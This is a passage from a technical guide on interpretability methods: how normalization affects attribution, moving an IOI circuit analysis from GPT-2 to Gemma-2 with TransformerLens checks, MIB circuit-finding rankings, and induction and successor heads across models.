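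Some components affect the output mainly through the normalization denominator. A confidence neuron, in the last MLP of a model, writes a long vector that affects all logits about equally. This has little direct effect on the ranking of tokens, but it lengthens the residual stream. The final normalization can then shrink all the logits, which makes the model less confident. Baroni and colleagues found three such neurons in GPT-2 medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. The loss rose in the original model and did not change in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was already much weaker in the control model, so the extra training explains part of the difference. Still, an analysis with fixed denominators would miss these neurons and any attention head that worked the same way.

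### Why attribution patching did not improve

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. Instead of rerunning the model for every patched value, one computes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to an activation $a$ and multiplies it by the change in that activation:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire model. It is exact only if the output responds linearly to the activation, so LayerNorm was a plausible cause when the estimates were wrong. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized value, so the gradient-based estimate leaves out any part of a patch that points along the existing vector.

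Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts by patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. Removing LayerNorm didn't reduce the errors, which were on average very slightly larger than in the control model. In an online summary of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they attribute the remaining error to other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs. That seems likely, since direct logit attribution skips those steps and attribution patching has to pass through them, but the experiment doesn't show which one is responsible. It also covers only patches to the whole residual stream, where attribution patching was already known to do badly. Patching a single head's output changes much less, and normalization might account for a larger share of the error there.

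Gemma-2's post-norm and final soft-cap add two sources of error to gradient-based attribution. If a patch changes the length of the sum of a layer's head outputs but not its direction, the post-norm cancels the patch, and the gradient correctly shows no effect. But if the patch reverses the sum's direction, the gradient still shows no effect even though the real one is large. The final soft-cap adds a smaller error. Its slope is 0.66 at a raw logit of 20 and rises toward 1 as the logit falls toward zero, so the gradient underestimates the effect of a patch that lowers the logit a lot. Measuring raw logits avoids the soft-cap error.

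### Has anyone removed RMSNorm?

Baroni and colleagues left newer models to future work, and no published study seems to have removed RMSNorm from a large pretrained model and then tested attribution on it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* removed normalization from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function and raised its loss by less than 0.01, but that model also used LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm.

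The closest result is from Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. They trained small models with RMSNorm and rotary embeddings on simple children's stories, and faded the normalization out during training. A gate $g$ mixes the RMSNorm with a fixed rescaling, where $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ a second set of gains:

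$$g\; \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)} + (1 - g)\; c\, \tilde\gamma \odot x$$

The gate falls smoothly from one to zero, after which the rescaling folds into the next matrix. Removing all but the final RMSNorm left validation loss 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in ordinary models of the same size. Removing the final one as well left it 0.8% to 1.8% higher. So small transformers can do without RMSNorm, at least on easy text. The largest of these models had 30 million parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues used GPT-2 for their experiments on pretrained models and did not test direct logit attribution.

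Their preferred setup wouldn't have made direct logit attribution more exact anyway, because it keeps the final normalization. They found training most stable with that normalization in place, because without it a model can lower its loss by making its logits larger. But it is the only normalization between the finished residual stream and the logits, so it causes all of the error that Baroni and colleagues measured. In Gemma-2, an exact result for each head would require removing the post-norms too.

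There is a cheaper way to get an exact direct effect in Gemma-2, which needs no retraining. After one ordinary run that saves every head's output, one does the following for each head:

1. Subtract the head's output from the sum for its layer, and apply the post-norm to the rest.
2. Subtract this result from what the layer originally wrote. The difference is what the head really added, including its effect on the other heads.
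3. Subtract that difference from the final residual stream, and apply the final normalization again.
4. Compute the logits of the two names, and compare them with the original ones.

In the two-head example, step 2 gives a direct effect of $(0.85, -0.28)$ for the first head, whose fixed-denominator share is $(0.85, 0)$, and $(-0.57, 1.13)$ for the second. These direct effects add up to $(0.28, 0.85)$, but the layer's output is $(0.85, 1.13)$. Fixed-denominator shares do sum to the output, so they are better for dividing it among the heads. Direct effects are better for claims about what would happen without a head. If the two methods rank a layer's heads very differently, the post-norm is the first thing to check. Neither method captures a head's effects through later layers, and measuring those requires patching or ablation.

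### Normalized queries and keys

Several newer models, among them Qwen3 and Gemma 3, apply an RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before rotating them. Like Gemma-2's soft-cap, this stops attention scores from growing too large during training, and Gemma 3 uses it in place of the caps. With $G_q$ and $G_k$ for the gains, $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the normalized vectors that the layer reads, and the offset $\Delta = i - j$, the score before the usual scaling is

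$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top G_q\, R^{-\Delta}\, G_k W_K\, x_j}{r(W_Q x_i)\; r(W_K x_j)}$$

The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two token vectors when the other stays fixed. With the gains folded in, it has the same form as the score in Gemma-2. The full score is not bilinear, because the denominators also depend on the token vectors, so doubling one feature in $x_j$ doesn't double that feature's contribution to the score. A script also has to keep each matrix both with and without the gains, since $r(W_Q x_i)$ uses the query weights without them.

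The query's denominator is the same for every token that a given token could attend to, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores. The key's denominator differs from token to token and can change which token gets the most attention. For example, a head with two dimensions, gains of one and no rotation might have the query $(1, 0)$ and the keys $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 0)$ for two tokens. The plain dot products are 4 and 2, so the first token gets more attention. After normalization, the keys become $(1.13, 0.85)$ and $(1.41, 0)$, and the second token gets more. A long key can therefore increase the attention a token gets in Gemma-2, whereas in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 only the key's direction matters, apart from the gains.

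Singular vectors or feature tables from the numerator can therefore still show which directions match, but they can't rank tokens reliably without the key denominators. The same applies to scores that classify heads from the weights alone, such as Bento's, if computed on one of these models. On a particular prompt, one can record both denominators and divide the score exactly among features, as with the post-norm. The post-norm's limitation also applies, because removing a feature from a key changes the key's length, which rescales the contributions of the remaining features.

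## How is a GPT-2 pipeline moved to Gemma-2 and checked?

Most mistakes made when changing architecture don't crash the script. Pairing the wrong rotary dimensions, using a gain of $w$ instead of $1 + w$, or centring the unembedding all produce numbers of a plausible size. It therefore makes sense to move the IOI pipeline from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B one step at a time and to test each step against a result known in advance.

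### Names, the first token and task accuracy

The logit difference compares one token for "Mary" with one for "John", so each name has to be a single token in both models. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 have different vocabularies, so a list of names filtered for GPT-2 needs filtering again for Gemma-2. "Mary" with a space in front is also a different token from "Mary" without one. If a prompt opens with "Mary", that name has no space in front, but the answer does. Starting the prompt with "When" avoids this mismatch.

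The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public test of circuit-finding methods that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes ready-made IOI prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that every name in these prompts is a single token in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that the library puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text prompt by default, even for models trained without one, because heads often use the first position as a default place for attention. Gemma-2's tokenizer also adds a BOS token. TransformerLens makes sure the prompt has only one, but a script that calls the Hugging Face tokenizer and then adds a BOS token by hand ends up with two. The extra token shifts every word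 by one position, so code with hard-coded positions reads the wrong word. Another mistake is to look up the ID of "Mary" with the BOS token still switched on, which returns two IDs instead of one.

Four assertions catch nearly all of this: the BOS ID appears once, at position 0; the first and second "John" are the same token; the answer is one token long; and the original prompt and the one used for patching have the same length.

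Task accuracy needs only the Hugging Face model. MIB includes a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% right, which is a reasonable minimum before looking for a circuit. Half of the prompts should begin "When Mary and John" and half "When John and Mary", so that a model which always prefers the first name scores 50%. Gemma-2 returns capped logits, but in 32-bit precision one can recover the raw ones for attribution:

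$$z = 30\,\mathrm{artanh}(\hat z / 30)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the capped logit and $z$ the raw one.

### Loading the model in TransformerLens 3

Much published code for GPT-2 loads the model with TransformerLens' `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. HookedTransformer is a separate implementation of the transformer, and the library maps each supported model's weights into it. In the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library's maintainer Larson (2026) calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version a latent source of bugs. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, deprecates HookedTransformer in favour of TransformerBridge, which runs the Hugging Face model itself and attaches hooks to it. HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

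The same script can give different numbers under HookedTransformer and the bridge. By default, HookedTransformer folded the normalization gains into the weights and centred the weights, while the bridge keeps them as released. For example, a GPT-2 script might take the dot product of a head's output with the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John". In HookedTransformer, that difference already included the gains of the final LayerNorm. On the bridge it doesn't, so the head attributions change even though the model's predictions are the same.

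Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. Its defaults suit GPT-2 but not Gemma-2:

| Setting | Default | For Gemma-2-2B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | On | Optional, in 32-bit only | The gains before each layer fold, those of the post-norm don't |
| `center_writing_weights` | On | Off | RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean |
| `center_unembed` | On | Off | The logit soft-cap isn't indifferent to a shift |
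| `fold_value_biases` | On | No effect | Gemma-2 has no attention biases |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | Off | Off | It mixes rotary pairs |

HookedTransformer automatically turns off `center_unembed` for models with a logit soft-cap and logs a warning. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* doesn't mention this exception for the bridge, so it is safer to turn the flag off by hand there. HookedTransformer also warns against folding weights at 16-bit precision and recommends loading the model without any processing. Gemma-2-2B needs about 10 GB at 32-bit precision, which fits on many single GPUs.

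The simplest arrangement for Gemma-2 is to leave the weights alone and put the gains into one's own formulas. The following lines keep the old hook names and the raw weights (Gemma also requires a Hugging Face access token):

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "google/gemma-2-2b", dtype=torch.float32)
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)
```

When weight processing is on, compatibility mode changes the weights in place, and only reloading the model restores the originals. TransformerLens also advises against enabling it twice, which is easy to do by accident when rerunning a notebook cell.

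Hugging Face models normally use a fast attention routine, "sdpa", that does not return the attention weights, so a hook cannot read them. The slower "eager" version computes them explicitly. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma2 module* forces eager attention when testing Gemma-2, and describes the two versions as mathematically equivalent with small numerical differences. For Gemma-2, this is true only if sdpa also applies the soft-cap to attention scores, and PyTorch's sdpa function has no soft-cap argument. Both the bridge and the reference model should therefore use eager attention.

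nnsight, a library for reading and editing the activations of any PyTorch model, also runs the Hugging Face code and leaves the weights unprocessed. It uses each model's own module names and leaves the division into heads to the user, though nnterp, a package built on nnsight, supplies common names across model families. Before version 3 of TransformerLens, fidelity to the original model was a good reason to prefer nnsight. Now the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Reading one activation with both tools is a cheap way to confirm where a hook sits.

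### Does the loaded model match the original?

The first numerical check compares the bridge's logits with those of the Hugging Face model. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005 in 32-bit precision with eager attention, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In bfloat16, rounding alone can cause differences approaching 0.01. Running both models in 64-bit precision helps tell rounding from a bug, because a rounding error shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude while a difference caused by a bug stays as large as before.

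The sample code on that page compares the models on a single token, which catches a missing embedding scale or a wrong gain. It misses a wrong rotation, a wrong query scale or a missing soft-cap on the attention scores, because the softmax gives a lone token a weight of 1 whatever its score. TransformerLens recommends moving on to five or ten tokens and then to longer inputs, which for IOI means comparing full prompts.

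If the logits disagree, the pattern of the error helps locate its cause. According to TransformerLens, logits that are flat or saturated at the extremes suggest a missing logit cap, and attention that collapses onto one token suggests a missing score cap. If the queries, keys and values look right but the logits are off everywhere, the rotary base or scaling is the likely cause.

With its default settings, compatibility mode centres GPT-2's unembedding, so the logits no longer match Hugging Face's. The probabilities should still match, so the comparison uses those instead.

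Gemma's embedding scale is worth testing separately, because TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about it. The Gemma-2 module's page describes weights that the library scales in advance, plus a conversion at the hook. According to the compatibility page, the Hugging Face embedding layer already does the scaling, so a conversion at the hook would apply it twice. The test divides the length of a token's vector at `embed.hook_out` by the length of that token's row in the released embedding matrix. The ratio should be 48. A ratio of 1 means the scale is missing, and a ratio of 2,304 means it was applied twice.

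Agreement with Hugging Face is weaker evidence with the bridge than it was with HookedTransformer, because the bridge runs Hugging Face's code. It confirms the settings, but the analyst's own formulas for heads still need testing.

### Caching heads and adding them up

An IOI prompt is short, so its attention patterns take up little memory, but the logits and head outputs take up more. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so the logits for a 20-token prompt occupy about 20 MB in 32-bit precision. IOI only requires the logits at the last position, so the rest need not be saved. Saving every head's output at the full residual width takes another 38 MB per prompt. Saving `hook_z` instead, which holds each head's mixed values before the output matrix, takes about 4 MB, and multiplying it by the output weights later gives the head outputs at the positions of interest.

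In Gemma-2-2B, `hook_z` should have 8 heads with 256 numbers each. Multiplying each head's part of `hook_z` by its output weights and summing over the eight heads should reproduce the attention layer's output before the post-norm. In GPT-2, the sum over the twelve heads equals the layer's output minus its output bias. Applying Gemma's post-norm to the sum and adding the result to the residual stream that entered the layer should then give the residual stream that reaches the MLP. This second comparison also shows whether a hook comes before or after the post-norm. HookedTransformer's `hook_attn_out` comes after it, while the bridge's `attn.hook_out` comes before it because it is the output of Hugging Face's attention module.

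The head contributions can add up to the correct total even if they are assigned to the wrong heads, because any split of the 2,048 numbers into eight parts gives the same total as long as the output matrix is split the same way. One can check that a part belongs to head 5 by rebuilding it from the values of KV head 2, weighted by head 5's attention pattern. This also catches mistakes in how query heads are grouped with KV heads.

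Direct logit attribution in Gemma-2 uses the fixed-denominator shares. With unfolded weights, the script also has to apply the final RMSNorm's gains to the unembedding vectors. The TransformerLens function that fetches these vectors, `tokens_to_residual_directions`, has a warning that its results may be incorrect without folding. On every prompt, the contributions of the 208 heads, the 26 MLPs and the embedding should add up to the logit difference before capping. In GPT-2, the sum also includes the position vector and the biases. If the difference in the model's output is smaller than the sum, the script is probably comparing the sum with the capped logits.

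### Patching a key before or after rotation

Patching in Gemma-2 requires a choice that doesn't exist in GPT-2. A script can replace a key before the model rotates it or after. Suppose it takes the key $k_p$ from position $p$ in one prompt and inserts it at position $t$ in another, and $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, with both vectors unrotated. The score before scaling is then

$$q_i^\top R^{\,t-i} k_p \quad \text{(patched before rotation)} \qquad\qquad q_i^\top R^{\,p-i} k_p \quad \text{(patched after rotation)}$$

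Patching before rotation and patching after it give the same result when $p = t$. Otherwise, patching before rotation gives the source token's content the target's position, while patching after rotation keeps the source's position.

IOI has a natural case of this. With a BOS token at position 0 and one token per word, "Mary" is at position 2 in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and at position 4 if the names trade places in the opening. The last token is at position 14. Moving the key of "Mary" from the first prompt to her position in the second gives an offset of 10 if the patch comes before rotation, and 12 if it comes after. For one rotary pair with query and key both $(1, 0)$, the scores are:

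| Speed of the pair | Patched before rotation | Patched after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radian per token | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 radian per token | 0.995 | 0.993 |

Comparing the effects of patching keys before and after rotation tests whether a head's attention depends on location. A head that finds names by content, using slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, would respond almost the same way to both patches, while a head that tracks distance could respond in opposite ways. The after-rotation patch is closer to the GPT-2 experiment, where a patched key also keeps its old position information.

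Patching after rotation can also create scores that the model never computes. If a key from position 10 is patched into position 4, the head compares the queries at positions 5 to 9 with a key rotated as though it came after them. Nothing in training constrained how the head handles such a key.

HookedTransformer has `hook_k` for the unrotated key and `hook_rot_k` for the rotated one. On the bridge, `attn.k.hook_out` is the output of the key projection, before rotation. Hugging Face stores keys in its KV cache after rotation, so an experiment that edits cached keys is editing rotated ones. Rotary embeddings don't rotate values.

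HookedTransformer also has an option, `use_attn_in`, for editing the entire input of one head, but turning it on for a model with grouped-query attention raises an error. A query head in Gemma-2 has no key or value input of its own to edit. The error message recommends `use_split_qkv_input`, which separates the inputs for queries, keys and values.

Two quick tests can check any patching code. The first replaces an activation with its own value from the same run, which should leave the logits unchanged. That test also passes if the hook never runs, so the second replaces the embeddings at every position with those of the other prompt, which should give exactly the other prompt's logits.

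### Rebuilding an attention score from the weights

Before reading anything off Gemma-2's QK matrices, one should be able to reproduce an attention pattern from them. For query head 5 of some layer, with the last token attending:

1. Divide each residual-stream vector that enters the layer by its root mean square, and multiply by the gains $1 + w$.
2. Apply the query weights of head 5 to the last token, and the key weights of KV head 2 to every token.
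3. Rotate the query and the keys by their positions, pairing each dimension in the first half with its counterpart in the second.
4. Take the dot products, divide by 16 and apply the soft-cap of 50.
5. Apply the softmax and compare the result with the recorded pattern.

The choice of head affects how much this tests. Head 0 maps to KV head 0 even if the script has the grouping wrong, so it can't reveal that error. Testing the soft-cap requires a head with a large score, because the soft-cap barely changes small ones. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the BOS token is also a poor choice, because its pattern would look right despite sizable errors in the other scores.

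To test the OV matrix in a similar way, the analyst applies $G_2 W_{OV} G_1$, which includes both sets of gains, to the token vectors that entered the layer, using the recorded attention weights and denominators. The result should equal the head's share of what the layer added to the residual stream. If it does, the analyst can run a copying test on the same matrix, having checked it against a real run.

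### Tests with known answers

Repeated random tokens are a good test of the code that reads attention patterns. The input is a BOS token, 50 random tokens, and the same 50 again. From each position in the second half, an induction head should attend 49 positions back, and its score is the average attention it gives there. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, the known induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 should have some of the highest scores.

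In a rotary model, a head that simply attended 49 tokens back would get the same score without matching any tokens. Repeating the test with blocks of 30 and 70 tokens rules this out. Drawing the random tokens from ordinary words also helps, since Gemma's vocabulary contains many special and unused entries.

The new script should also run on GPT-2 small and reproduce the published result. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, the mean logit difference should be close to 3.56. The name movers should raise the logit of the correct name, and the negative name movers should lower it. TransformerLens links to a tutorial from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that replicates the study and can serve as a second reference.

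Checks on GPT-2 don't test the code for rotation, shared keys or the post-norm, because GPT-2 never uses it. Testing the pipeline on Pythia-160M and then Qwen2.5-0.5B before Gemma-2 helps, because each has only some of Gemma-2's features. If the checks pass on Qwen2.5 and fail on Gemma-2, there is much less code to search for the bug.

### Does the ranking of circuit-finding methods carry over?

Going through heads by hand is slow, so many researchers prefer to find circuits with an algorithm. Most of these algorithms first worked on GPT-2, and the MIB benchmark can be used to test them on other models. Its tasks include IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, and school science questions. A second track tests methods for finding single variables inside activations.

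For circuits, each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them, called edges. MIB keeps the top-ranked ones at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and gives everything else its value from a counterfactual prompt. With $m$ for the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ for the full model and $\emptyset$ for an empty circuit, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

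MIB then averages over the circuit sizes to get two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components that oppose the right answer can outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so a score of 0 means the circuits behave just like the model.

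Arad and colleagues report the results of a 2025 competition on MIB along with earlier baselines. Seven methods have CPR scores for IOI on all four models:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
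| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| NAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| NAP | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

EAP applies attribution patching to edges, and NAP applies it to whole components. IG (integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead of taking it at one. The method in the first row, by Nikankin and colleagues, filters out edges whose effect changes sign between samples of the data, then chooses the circuit by integer linear programming.

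The top three methods are the same on every model, and the rank correlation with GPT-2's column is 0.93 for Gemma-2, 0.89 for Llama-3.1 and 0.67 for Qwen2.5. Most of the disagreement on Qwen2.5 comes from plain EAP, which drops from fourth place to last. This favours integrated gradients over a single gradient when porting the IOI pipeline. CMD can't separate the top three methods, which all score between 0.01 and 0.04 on each of the four models.

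Isolating Path Effects (Brunello et al., *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) performed much worse on Qwen2.5-0.5B than on GPT-2. The method scores entire paths from the input to the logits instead of single edges. On GPT-2 it recovered the known IOI circuit and tied for the best CMD, at 0.02. On Qwen2.5-0.5B its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. Qwen2.5-0.5B has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small and therefore vastly more paths, so the larger search could explain the worse result just as easily as rotary embeddings or shared keys could.

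A method's ranking can depend more on the task than on the model. On Llama-3.1, NAP has the lowest CPR of the seven methods on IOI, at 0.26, and the second highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 1.69. The rank correlation between the methods' scores on these two tasks is −0.36. A method that works for IOI on both GPT-2 and Gemma-2 may be a poor choice for another task on Gemma-2.

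## Which types of head appear across architectures?

The claim that Gemma-2 "has induction heads too" can mean at least four things: that a Gemma head shows the same attention pattern as a GPT-2 induction head, that removing it has the same effect, that its QK and OV matrices produce the behavior by the same mechanism, or that it sits at the same relative depth (layer number divided by the number of layers).

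A model can repeat random strings without using the usual induction pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on that pattern, and some still learned to repeat random strings by reading the information from neighboring positions. Evidence of the behavior therefore does not establish that the pattern is present, though people often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other.

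None of the four claims is about particular head numbers, because those change even between training runs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained the same 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds, and each version used different heads to recall a code word from earlier in the text.

### Induction heads

The repeated-token test from the previous section gives a prefix-matching score, which measures a head's attention pattern. An induction head must also copy the token it attends to. The usual copying test uses direct logit attribution on the same repeated sequences to measure how much the head raises the logit of the correct next token. In Gemma-2, this attribution requires the fixed-denominator shares.

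Researchers disagree about whether the copying test is worth running. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, because nearly all heads have some copying ability, so a copying score doesn't single out induction heads. Results from *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) suggest otherwise. Its search for the training examples that lead small Pythia models to develop induction heads worked better with a probe that covered both the attention pattern and what the head writes than with a probe for the attention pattern alone. Prefix matching may well be enough to list candidate heads, but a claim about mechanism needs both tests, because the attention pattern reflects only the QK half of the head.

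The most direct causal evidence from a Gemma model comes from an informal source, *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for the interpretability library Penzai. The tutorial ran the first-generation Gemma 2B on a string of 20 random digits written twice. The model's accuracy was about 5–10% on the first copy and rose to 80–100% after four digits of the second. The tutorial then forced heads 11.3, 14.0 and 14.4 to attend only to the BOS token, where they tend to attend when there is nothing to copy. This brought copying accuracy close to chance.

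In Gemma 2B, all eight query heads in a layer share one KV head. The intervention changes a single query head's attention pattern, so the shared keys and values don't confound the result, and it serves as a causal test in a model with RoPE, RMSNorm and shared keys. However, Penzai describes the work as exploratory, and most of the analysis concerns one string of digits. Knocking out the five best candidates also hurt copying on a list of random words, but only slightly affected copying on a repeated English warning, where the model presumably had other ways to predict the next word.

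Xu ran a more careful version on GPT-2, Pythia and two models from the OLMo family, none of which uses GQA. In each of them, removing three to six induction heads did much more damage than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. However, the larger models could barely do the task to begin with. Baseline performance was 4.05% in Pythia-1B, 1.00% in OLMo-1B and 4.80% in OLMoE, so there was very little to lose. (Venkatesh's ablations in Qwen2.5 also damaged induction, with the problem that one ablation there disables several query heads.)

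An induction head can pass both tests and still matter little for a task that looks like copying. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies how small models read the final answer off their own written arithmetic. It compared the 20 heads with the most causal importance for this step with the top 20 induction heads. Seven heads appeared on both lists in Gemma, five in Llama and two in Qwen, compared with 1.9, 0.8 and 1.2 expected by chance. These chance values assume 208, 512 and 336 heads, which fit the paper's p-values and match Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. If those are the models, all three use RoPE, GQA and RMSNorm, so none of these features can explain why the overlap is clearly above chance in Gemma but not in Qwen.

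Relative depth varies a lot:

| Model | Layers | Induction heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 | 0.42–0.58 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 11.3, 14.0, 14.4 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 15.0 | 0.58 |

Induction heads can appear outside the middle layers, where GPT-2 has them, so searching only the middle layers of a new model could miss some. In Gemma-2-2B, weaker induction heads appear as early as layer 4 and as late as layer 22.

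There is less evidence about the mechanism. Knocking out an induction head doesn't test whether a previous-token head feeds its keys, as in Elhage and colleagues' account, because removing any head that copies would do similar damage. Bento at least examines the weights, finding that induction heads have QK matrices that change little with offset. Establishing the full mechanism in Gemma-2-2B would require removing the previous-token information from the keys and showing that the induction pattern disappears.

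### A survey of all 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B

Tests for induction heads look for only one type of head. Adler, Byers and Crovella used a more open-ended method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026). They predicted each head's output from its average behavior and ranked the heads by how badly the prediction failed.

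The prediction uses two averages over about two million tokens of web text. $W_{st}$ is the average attention the head gives from token $s$ to token $t$ when both are present, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector it moves from $t$. In a context $X$ that ends in $s$, the predicted output is

$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t$$

This ignores word order and whatever the context has added to each token's meaning. (The formula is for contexts without repeated tokens; the full version handles repeats.) For each token $s$, one averages the real outputs and the predicted outputs over all contexts, removes the part common to all tokens, and takes one minus the cosine between the two. A head's score is the average of this value over roughly a thousand common tokens. A score near 0 means the head does what its averages predict.

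Induction head 15.0 has the highest prefix-matching score in Gemma-2-2B, 0.94, and ranked third of the model's 208 heads. The ranking used ordinary text with no repeated random strings. Heads 4.4, 17.3 and 22.4, with prefix-matching scores from 0.33 to 0.37, also ranked in the top fifteen. In GPT-2 small, three induction heads ranked in the top twenty by the same method.

The prediction also fails for these heads for a similar reason in both models. Part of the error comes from unusual attention and the rest from unusual content in the attended tokens. For head 15.0, unusual attention accounts for 60% of the error, compared with an average of 52% across Gemma's heads. The share is also about 60% for GPT-2's three induction heads. This makes sense because which token an induction head attends to depends on what came earlier in the text, and an average over many texts can't capture that.

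However, the result depends on the order of averaging. If the error is computed at each occurrence and then averaged, head 15.0 falls from rank 3 to rank 203. Ordinary text rarely contains the repeats that trigger this head, so it usually does nothing unexpected. GPT-2's induction heads drop in the same way. Anyone who tried only this second version would conclude that the method misses induction heads. The top-ranked head in Gemma, 13.7, has a prefix-matching score of zero and no known role.

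Heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token are at the bottom of the ranking. They include GPT-2's three duplicate-token heads from the IOI circuit and five Gemma heads with the same pattern, two of which rank lowest of all. A head that always attends to its own token type is easy to predict from averages. This is a second pattern that appears in both models, though nobody has shown that the Gemma heads have the same effect as the GPT-2 heads.

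Gemma-2-2B lacks the cluster of early-layer position heads found in GPT-2. Five of GPT-2's top seven heads are in layers 1 and 2 and write out position information, whereas only one of Gemma-2-2B's top fifteen is in the first four layers. Adler and colleagues attribute this difference to RoPE, which keeps absolute position out of the values.

They also point out that Gemma has no independent catalogue of heads to check the survey against. They could compare their GPT-2 ranking with roles other researchers had established by patching, but they could compare their Gemma ranking only with their own behavioral scores. So the survey is good evidence that induction and duplicate-token patterns exist in Gemma-2-2B, but weak evidence about everything else on the list.

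### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found them with a test that needs only the weights. It passes each token's embedding through the first MLP, then through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens. A head succeeds on "Monday", for example, if it gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other weekday.

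In Pythia-1.4B, the input to the best successor head, 12.0, contains features for the last digit of a number. A linear probe trained to read that digit from numerals also worked on 94 of 102 other tokens, such as month names and weekdays. Gould and colleagues report similar features in the other models. But when they swapped one digit feature for another to change the head's output, the method failed for weekdays and letters, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

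*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) gives head 9.1 of GPT-2 small a successor score of 87% on numerals and 91% on number words, compared with an average of about 3% for all heads. But the head doesn't turn one month into the next. It is at a relative depth of 0.75, while Pythia-1.4B's successor head is at 0.50.

Gould and colleagues measured the effect of head 12.0 on ordinary text by replacing its direct contribution to the logits with an average. Sequences accounted for only 38% of the improvement in loss that they traced to the head. It also helped the model complete acronyms, such as "MR" for a phrase beginning "Medical Research". A head with the same successor score in another model might have a different second function, which the test on weights would not detect.

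The Llama-2-7B model in their comparison has RoPE and RMSNorm but not GQA, so the weight test has covered two of Gemma-2's three main changes. In a causal test, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* ablated heads in Llama-2-7B on sequences that count up in steps and found several that mattered, including 16.0 and 20.17, but did not establish what head 16.0 does. Neither paper ran a causal test in a model with GQA.

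The weight test is easy to port because it uses only the OV half of the head. In Pythia, the first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so its only input is the embedding. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, the first MLP also receives the output of the first attention layer, which the formula omits. A Gemma-2 version would have to include the normalizations before and after that MLP and replace $W_{OV}$ with $G_2 W_{OV} G_1$.

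### Copy-suppression and retrieval heads

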